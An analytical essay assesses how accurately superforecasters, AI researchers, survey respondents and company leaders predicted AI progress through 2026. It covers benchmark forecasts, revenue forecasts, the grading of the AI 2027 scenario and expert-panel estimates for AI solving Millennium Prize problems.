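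Before any questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute used how well participants predicted each other's answers as a substitute for accuracy. It reported in 2023 that the people who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. But Karger and colleagues also found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. People often assume that others think as they do, so anyone with an unusually high estimate would tend to predict other people's answers badly, however good they were at forecasting events. Real outcomes have since shown no link between accuracy and risk estimates, so the earlier result is weak evidence for the low estimates.

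### The questions for 2030

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. Several concern AI or its effects on the economy:

- the date of the first publicly known advanced AI
- US spending on computer research and development
- labour force participation in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries
- the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services

AI can do very well on a test long before it changes how many people work, so the economic questions could add information that benchmarks can't. They are also harder to interpret, because labour force participation also depends on ageing, schooling and recessions, and a forecaster could predict it correctly while being wrong about AI.

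Other questions cover global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, carbon capture, solar and wind power's share of electricity, and nuclear weapons causing significant casualties. Both groups also expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. These results will show whether the people who did well on questions about 2024 also do well over eight years, and whether the best forecasters over that period hold different views on extinction. The institute will still have the same small number of participants, but more questions should make each person's score less dependent on luck.

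One unusual question is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent AI, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Relying on one person avoids arguments over how to define AGI, but it makes the outcome depend on Bostrom's own standards and his willingness to make such a statement.

If Bostrom affirms it, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given that outcome 99% and the experts 91%, a ratio of only about 1.1. Under the Brier rule, the experts' 9% scores better on average than the superforecasters' 1% if the true chance is above 5%, the midpoint. So the experts' forecast could well be the better one and still score worse in 2030, and a "no" from Bostrom would be very little reason to prefer the superforecasters'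 judgement about AGI.

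## Did people who expected fast progress forecast it better?

Participants in the XPT mostly expected too little progress in AI, so people who expected faster progress may be more reliable forecasters. Since late 2024, many of them have published forecasts for 2025 and 2026, and enough of the dates have passed to assess their accuracy.

### A survey of people who expected AI soon

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The organisers recruited through X, a mailing list and their own contacts, and 421 people responded (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). The respondents were not representative of AI researchers. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, found that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply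 than people by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. By contrast, the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave it a 50% chance by 2047. Three-quarters of the AI Digest respondents gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

Five of the questions concerned benchmarks. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, on which a strong reference solution scores 1. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix reported faults in Python software, Cybench uses tasks from hacking competitions, and OSWorld uses simple computer chores. FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. Respondents also forecast AI companies' annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) and the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll.

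| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
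| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts missed by an average of 10 points, while a forecast of "no change" would have missed by 40. Only the SWE-bench forecast was too high. The respondents were less accurate outside the benchmarks, where they expected about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Their forecasts of whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of dangerous capabilities had mixed results.

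The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because of timing. In December, partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24% on FrontierMath, up from the previous best of 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30 points below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10 points above it. Combined, the two groups had a median of 40%, which was much closer to the result than either group's median.

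Some of the underestimates came from the organisers' background material. It listed the best score on Cybench as 35%, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. The revenue figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from that newer starting figure. The old figure therefore accounts for roughly half of the miss (in ratio terms). The rest came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold.

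Between a third and two-fifths of those who answered each question also gave an 80% range. Pooled over the seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the outcome. That is far better than the British experts managed with their Covid forecasts, but it rests on only seven outcomes. All 146 ranges for SWE-bench succeeded or failed against the same score, and a different score could have sunk most of them together. (Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing, so the coverage figure for that benchmark may be out of date.)

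### Short and long timelines

The respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but they were no more accurate. Epoch AI reports that their mean score on the five benchmarks was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for people who expected such machines later. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time if the two groups were equally accurate (p = 0.39).

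This comparison can't show how AI sceptics would have done, because the survey included hardly any. Most of the people with "long" timelines expected human-level machines between 2031 and 2040, still sooner than the typical AI researcher. People can also expect fast benchmark progress but late human-level AI. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. He and Eli Lifland, who expects it much sooner, disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards it.

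Some well-known people who expected fast progress did well individually. Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors model had underestimated algorithmic progress, came third. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. The Project, a small group that forecasts rapid AI progress, named only staff who agreed to be named, so these ranks may overstate how well the group did. Lifland stayed anonymous because he had chosen the scoring method and was deciding how the questions resolved. Daniel Kokotajlo's 41st place is better than it looks, because he answered before o3 and came 8th among the 138 people who did so.

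The three staff members gained most on Cybench, where progress exceeded the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose less than most respondents expected. Each did worst on a coding or machine learning benchmark where he had overestimated progress.

Binksmith and colleagues note that several prominent researchers, including Cotra, shared their forecasts and that some respondents may have been their followers. If respondents based their answers on the same few people's forecasts, the median reflects far fewer than 421 independent judgements.

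### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In it, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario can't receive a Brier score because it describes a single course of events without probabilities. The group instead estimated a "pace of progress" for each number in the scenario, where 1 means progress is on schedule and 0.5 means it is half as fast as the scenario describes.

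OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion about two months after that, in June 2025. OpenAI took about six months, reaching it in October, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), progress overall was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Revenue was slightly ahead and computing power was mostly on schedule, but coding benchmarks were well behind. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5% by then and 80.9% by the end of the year.

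The 65% depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The group preferred the lower figure, arguing that computing power is a less direct sign of AI's abilities. This choice is reasonable, and it is somewhat reassuring that it made the scenario look worse.

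METR, the organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI system completes with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon at an 80% success rate was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a corrected version of the group's forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph the group originally shared, which contained an error. Because that graph would have misled a reader who relied on it in 2025, 0.66 seems the fairer grade for the published forecast, and 1.04 for the model behind it.

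In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and used 75% for their calculations. They calculate that, at that pace, AI would become so good at coding by mid-2027 that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. However, they had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the change from 65% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up.

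The forecasters made their largest error on public concern. In the update, they wondered whether they had chosen the wrong measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. One reader objected that this impression came from the sort of people who react to AI news, and that the poll deserved more trust. An AI Futures author agreed that others should trust the poll more, but suggested that the group should perhaps have left public concern out altogether, because it doesn't affect how fast AI improves. The reader accepted this argument, and it is a good one, but dropping the worst miss after seeing the result would have raised the forecasters' grade. Forecasters who grade themselves will always be able to find some good arguments of this kind, which is why the list of measures should be fixed in advance.

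A pace below 1 also doesn't prove that the forecasters were too optimistic. Todd points out that the scenario shows the course of events they considered single most likely, which came earlier than their median. Lifland's median for full coding automation was 2030, several years after the scenario's date, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate than the December 2028 date their model gave at the time.

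Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the scenario is much further from reality than these grades suggest. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about their employees' work, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. In the scenario, AI can by now complete tasks that take a person months, so Naam estimates that it overstated the length of these tasks by more than a hundredfold.

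Much of that gap comes from comparing two different scales. The scenario's forecast was for METR-style tasks, which are well defined and easy to check, and its writers had warned that real work could be much harder. The forecast was not far off on METR's own tasks. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied, because a difference of scale alone wouldn't change the growth rate. But researchers also hand over harder work as AI improves, which would make the internal figure grow more slowly than AI's actual ability. His data are a good reason to doubt that benchmark time horizons describe real research work, but a weaker reason to think that AI is improving slowly.

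### Cotra and Todd score themselves

Cotra reviewed her answers to the AI Digest survey on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, but her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was only a little over half the true figure. This reverses the usual complaint that enthusiasts are right about test scores and wrong about commercial value. She still came third, so her overall error must have been smaller than most people's.

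In January 2026, Cotra registered new forecasts, including five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones at about 20%. By August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She had expected AI to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and several AI systems got perfect scores. AI also made enough mathematical discoveries that she considered her 20% forecast about publishing in a top journal "beaten in spirit". But she could find no clear case of AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, which was one of her 80% tasks, and organising a wedding still looked far out of reach. She notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

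Todd's October 2026 review covers 18 months and many more forecasters. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better but were still too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These are some of the forecasts he discusses. (Several come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.)

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
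|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours passed in April 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
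| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Researchers' median: about 2054; Todd: 7% by end of 2027 | 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel on the first two questions, but his forecasts were still far too low. The mathematics forecasts were worse. In December 2024, over a thousand AI researchers forecast when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million reward each. Their median answer was 28 years too late.

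Todd chose which forecasts to include and scored many of them before their deadline. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but most could not yet have proved too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies could still prove too high. Scoring early therefore makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates, and this also applies to Cotra's August review. The misses in the table still count, because no result in the last two months of 2026 could make a forecast of 32% on FrontierMath look accurate. But simply comparing the number of forecasts that were too slow with the number that were too fast would be misleading.

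Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the earlier trend, so he often forecast a result halfway between the two. This is sensible when both are equally likely. If the slower trend would take a benchmark to 30% and the faster one to 70%, a forecast of 50% limits the error to 20 points. But it will miss whichever trend holds, and on most benchmarks it will miss in the same direction. Many of the underestimates Todd lists may therefore come from one judgement about the pace of progress, which forecasters had good reason to be unsure about.

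He also found that he had misread benchmark scores. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, when it was a doubling, comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and he says his forecasts have been more accurate since then.

### What company leaders said

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, checked the claim seven months later in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He charitably interpreted it as applying only to Anthropic, and estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines the company added to its shared code, although some teams had reached 90%. By then Amodei had called the prediction "absolutely true" within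 Anthropic, before adding that it held "on many teams".

Greenblatt took Amodei's remark to mean a probability of around 65% that this would happen within six months, which leaves around 35% for the actual outcome, that it did not. He thinks his own forecast would have given that outcome slightly more than twice as much probability, beating Amodei's by a little over one bit on the log score. That is a modest difference, and it comes from a single question.

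Later figures are closer to the prediction but still short of it. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, January 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, had written no code himself for more than two months. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes him as saying that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code came from AI. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts AI's share of merged code at "more than 80%" in May 2026, 14 months after Amodei's remark. That share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so Amodei correctly expected an enormous change but expected it too soon. The official figure is also lower than Cherny's, which shows why an executive's casual remark is poor evidence that another executive's prediction has come true.

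OpenAI did better on a target of its own. Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was aiming for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached this goal. It defined an "intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, but the definition allows for such help, so OpenAI can fairly say that it met the target. However, OpenAI set and defined the target, measured the result and could direct its staff towards meeting it, so its success shows good planning at least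 as much as forecasting skill.

Anthropic's most important prediction will soon be testable. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, no other AI company appeared to have an official date for AGI. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also said in January 2026 that AI was six to twelve months from doing most software engineering from start to finish, which means by January 2027 at the latest.

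Todd suggests that when a leader says something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18. The 90% claim roughly fits this rule, since Anthropic was getting close after 14 months. It is less clear how to apply the rule to longer forecasts, because it could mean that things happen up to a year late or that they take up to three times as long as predicted. Anthropic's date for powerful AI was about two years away when the company gave it. On the first reading, powerful AI should arrive by early 2028, while on the second it could take until 2031. A few short-range claims aren't enough to tell which reading is right.

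Leaders and other public commentators look worse in Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, which evaluates 12 public predictions about 2025. Nine were overestimates of AI progress. Elon Musk, for example, had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Only one, Taylor's own, was clearly an underestimate. Taylor points out that people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to make striking predictions about the near future, so her list can't show what most forecasters expected.

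One of the nine failed predictions gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None had done so by the deadline, but less than a year later a proof found with AI settled one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The researchers whose median was 2054 were much further from the true date, yet none of their predictions had failed by the end of 2025. A list of missed deadlines, like Armstrong and Sotala's list of expired dates, records only the errors of people who predicted early dates.

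### One benchmark, three verdicts

FrontierMath appears in several of these records, and depending on the forecast one picks, people were far too slow, about right or too fast.

| Who forecast, and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents before o3, December 2024 | About 10% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| All AI Digest respondents, by January 2025 | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
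| AI Digest respondents after o3 | About 50% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| The writer of Epoch AI's analysis, May 2025 | Clearly above 50% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | About 80% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |

These people all took AI progress seriously, so their general outlook doesn't explain the differences. Recent news explains some of them, because the best score the first respondents had seen was 2%, while the later ones had seen 24%. Epoch AI thinks that people, including its own writer, reacted slightly too strongly to o3. The period being forecast also matters. Scores rose by about 17 points between o3's announcement and the end of 2025, and then by more than 50 in the next nine months. Someone who expected a steady, rapid rise could easily have forecast too high a score for 2025 and too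 low a score for 2026.

The answer also depends on what was being forecast. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, has said that AI models become more impressive as quickly as people with short timelines expect, but more useful only as quickly as people with long timelines expect. The missing birthday party and the short tasks in OpenAI's data support his view. Revenue is a strong counterexample, because it grew faster than even the AI Digest respondents expected. In September 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in *AI 2027*.

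People who expected fast progress made better forecasts of AI benchmarks, mathematics and revenue than most superforecasters and researchers did in 2025 and 2026. Among people who already expected a lot of progress, those who expected even more were not measurably more accurate. Their advantage over superforecasters and researchers probably comes partly from one correct judgement, that the faster trend of 2024 would continue. If progress had returned to the earlier trend, their forecasts would have been too high on nearly every benchmark, and the superforecasters would now have the better record.

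## What do repeated expert panels and forecasting platforms show?

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people about once a month and is due to run until 2028. This gives them a chance to show that they learn from their mistakes, which a single survey does not. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts took part at launch, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and more than a thousand members of the public answer the same questions. The superforecasters earned that label in the intelligence community's tournaments or on Good Judgment Open, so their record is again mostly in geopolitics.

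### Why ask the same people again

When AI Impacts repeated its 2016 questions in 2022, it asked a new group of researchers. Any difference between the two sets of answers could mean that researchers had changed their minds, or just that different researchers had replied. LEAP can subtract each person's earlier answer from their new one. Suppose answers have standard deviation s, n people reply each time, and ρ is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. The standard error of the average change is

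s√(2(1 − ρ)/n).

When two surveys use separate samples, the correlation between their answers (ρ) is zero. If ρ is 0.8 in a panel that answers both surveys, the panel measures the change as precisely as two separate samples that are each five times its size.

Repeated answers also make it possible to test how people use evidence. A forecaster's estimate should already account for the news they expect, so they shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise it. A single upward revision may just reflect surprising news, but a forecaster who revises upward on many questions over many years probably started too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that LEAP may also help identify which experts update best.

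The first repeated question was how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale devised by the election forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the mean answers of people who replied both times.

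| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts. But of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than a level and 11% (about 29) fell by more than a level. If large rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five, so much of the large movement may be noise. The 264 are about two-thirds of the experts and superforecasters on the original panel, and they may differ from those who didn't answer again.

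Nobody can check these answers until 2040, but they fit a wider change in how superforecasters' views compare with experts'. In the XPT, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did. By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than its experts on some questions. One question was about a demanding version of AGI that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. Assuming it arrives this century, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

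### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize solution

In August and September 2025, LEAP's panellists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The experts' median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The 20% figure has been widely and accurately reported, but the 10% estimate for 2027 is more relevant because the event happened in 2026.

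On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Problem about whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. It took 88 hours, as Metz reports in *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'*. In October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page solution to another Millennium Problem, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics. A group led by the physicist David Gross is examining it, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026).

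Many of LEAP's low forecasters had pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. If solutions keep arriving at that rate, the chance of another is

1 − e^(−t/25)

after t years. From September 2025, this gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The experts' first two medians are almost identical to these figures. Few of them can have reached their answers this way, but for the years up to 2030 the median expert was no more accurate than someone who knew only the history of the prize and assumed that AI would have a hand in the next solution.

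The more confident panellists often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were perhaps 12 to 18 months from solving one of the problems. He turned out to mean Navier–Stokes, and he was about right on the problem and the date, although a rival company solved it first. One more sceptical expert cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. He had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the problems.

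Several platforms gave AI a better chance than LEAP's experts did. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* stood at 24% in April 2025, and *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% that July. A Metaculus question by isinlor (2020), on whether AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved, stood at 38% in November 2025. The table shows the Brier scores if all the questions resolve as "yes".

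| Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, by end of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Manifold, by end of 2027 | 24% | 0.58 |
| LEAP experts, by end of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 |
| Manifold, before 2030 | 31% | 0.48 |
| Metaculus, next problem to fall | 38% | 0.38 |

All five scores are worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question, but they depend largely on one event. Over the same period, Manifold's users gave that event 2.4 times the probability that LEAP's experts did, which is only slight evidence that Manifold's users are better forecasters. Todd, who generally expected fast progress, had given the event a 7% probability.

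Metaculus users seem to have been less surprised that somebody solved a Millennium Prize Problem than that AI did. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* stood at 58%, counting a solution by anyone. Multiplying that by the 38% chance that AI would be the next solver gives 22% for a solution by AI, close to Manifold's 24%. This is only a rough check because the forecasts come from different dates.

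### The 5% forecast

The blog Astral Codex Ten reports a lower figure, saying that in summer 2026 forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. It attributes the figure to top human forecasters and AI forecasting systems in general, without specifying how many there were, who they were or what would have counted as a solution. The figure is not one of LEAP's 2025 forecasts, so it shouldn't count toward LEAP's record.

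If the 5% is accurate, it's harder to defend than the panel's 10%. The forecasters had gone somewhat above the historical rate, which would give about 2% for the roughly six months left in the year, but they had also seen far more evidence than the panel had in 2025. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* lists AI's work in mathematics over the preceding year, including substantial contributions to dozens of problems posed by Paul Erdős and progress on ten other long-standing ones.

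### What counts as a solution

These questions may not all resolve the same way. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach, and OpenAI's researchers passed ideas between teams of AI agents, so neither proof clearly qualifies. LEAP's wording, "substantially assist", fits both proofs much better.

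In January 2025, 14 people on Metaculus gave this stricter event a 39% chance of happening before 2030. By June 2026, less than three months before the Navier–Stokes solution, there were 17 forecasters and the figure had fallen to 26.5%. With so few people, one or two new forecasts could explain the fall.

Some of LEAP's panellists also seem to have forecast whether the prize would be awarded rather than whether AI could do the mathematics. The Clay Institute must wait at least two years after publication before it pays, and many panellists with low forecasts argued that this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible to meet. Their forecasts may therefore be poor evidence of what they thought AI could do. The institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize for the Riemann proof, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*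 (2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, notes that the rules predate AI.

### When a 20% event happens

An event that experts thought 20% likely has happened. This alone doesn't show that they were wrong, because about one in five events given that probability should happen, and a panel would be miscalibrated if none ever did.

It takes many forecasts to show that a forecaster's probabilities are wrong. If a forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 20% chance each and is right, two should happen on average. Five or more would happen only about 3% of the time, and six or more less than 1% of the time, so either result would be a good reason to doubt the forecaster.

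The second Millennium solution, the Riemann proof, is weaker evidence of such a pattern than it might seem. If solutions arrived independently, at the rate implied by the experts' 10%, the chance of two or more by the end of 2027 would be about 1 in 200. That figure overstates the evidence against the panel, because AI that can solve one of these problems is much more likely to be able to solve another.

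Repeated misses in the same direction on different kinds of question would be more worrying, and LEAP's benchmark forecasts look like the start of such a pattern.

| Question | Median expert | Reached so far |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard problems), 2026 | 14% | 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| The same, end of 2030 | 33% | 33%, as above |
| FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
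| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The LiveCodeBench comparison is the closest thing to an accuracy report that LEAP has produced about its own forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert substantially underestimates progress, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 forecast almost immediately. One reader replied that this 33% was just five problems out of 15. Earlier models had each solved one, but not the same one, and between them they had solved three. The advance in what AI as a whole could do was therefore from three problems to five, which is less dramatic. With 15 problems, each one is worth nearly seven percentage points, and the best of many models will often owe something to luck. The forecast was still too low, but by less than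 the percentages suggest. (Todd's figure of 53% for the same benchmark presumably comes from a different set of problems.)

The experts missed by more on FrontierMath. Only 23% of them had a central forecast of 90% or more for 2030. If Todd's 94% covers the same tiers of problems as LEAP's question, AI passed most of the experts' central forecasts for 2030 four years early. The public's median forecast, 50%, was further off.

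Before 2030, LEAP's forecasts for that year can be proven too low but not too high, so the panel may still turn out to have been too optimistic on other questions. Many of its questions concern slower changes, such as AI's share of electricity use or of working hours, and most of those will not resolve for years.

### An out-of-date starting point

When the eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. (Todd says the record passed three hours in April, presumably because Anthropic announced the model then.) The experts' median will be too low if the record rises by more than about 20 minutes in the nearly eight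 months left in the year.

The experts' starting point was a bigger problem than their growth assumption. They started from 1.5 hours on 20 April and forecast 3.4 hours by the end of December, which means doubling about every seven months. The same growth from 3.1 hours on 8 May would give about 6.6 hours by the end of the year, nearly twice their forecast and close to Todd's six hours. The AI Digest respondents made a similar mistake by starting from old revenue figures.

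The panel's longer-range forecasts are odder. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030. Going from a 3.4-hour horizon at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 would mean doubling only about once every three years, about a fifth of the growth rate the experts expected for 2026. The superforecasters' date, 2028, implies a doubling every 20 months. A slowdown on this scale is possible, and medians from two questions may not describe any one person's view. But anyone who expected growth to continue at the 2026 rate, even from the old 1.5-hour figure, should have answered 2027.

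### A probability that wasn't one

The institute misdescribed LEAP's best-known number when it published its first results in November 2025. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely resemble a "rapid" scenario of AI progress, and a 28% chance that it would most closely resemble a "slow" one. The institute had asked experts what share of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, so the 23% was the share that the average expert expected to choose "rapid".

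Two people with very different beliefs could both answer 23%. One might be sure that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" and that most of the others will choose "moderate", and so see almost no chance that "rapid" will win. The other might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will.

Some early summaries also left out the words "most closely", which made it sound as if the whole scenario had a 23% chance of coming true. After readers pointed out these problems, the institute corrected the wording. Anyone who still quotes the 23% as the experts' probability of rapid progress, or compares it with company leaders' predictions, is using a number that LEAP never collected. (The 23% of experts who expected FrontierMath scores of at least 90% is a separate figure, and is a share of people too.)

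In a survey in early 2026, the panel forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment, the company that runs Good Judgment Open, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post made the superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did. Good Judgment has a business interest in human forecasters, but readers can check its complaint against the full report. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the institute announced that AI systems had probably drawn level with skilled humans on the benchmark. This doesn't settle the panel's question, which was when AI would beat superforecasters.

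A small difference in wording also decided whether an event counted toward a question in the ninth survey. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

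### Markets with a million results

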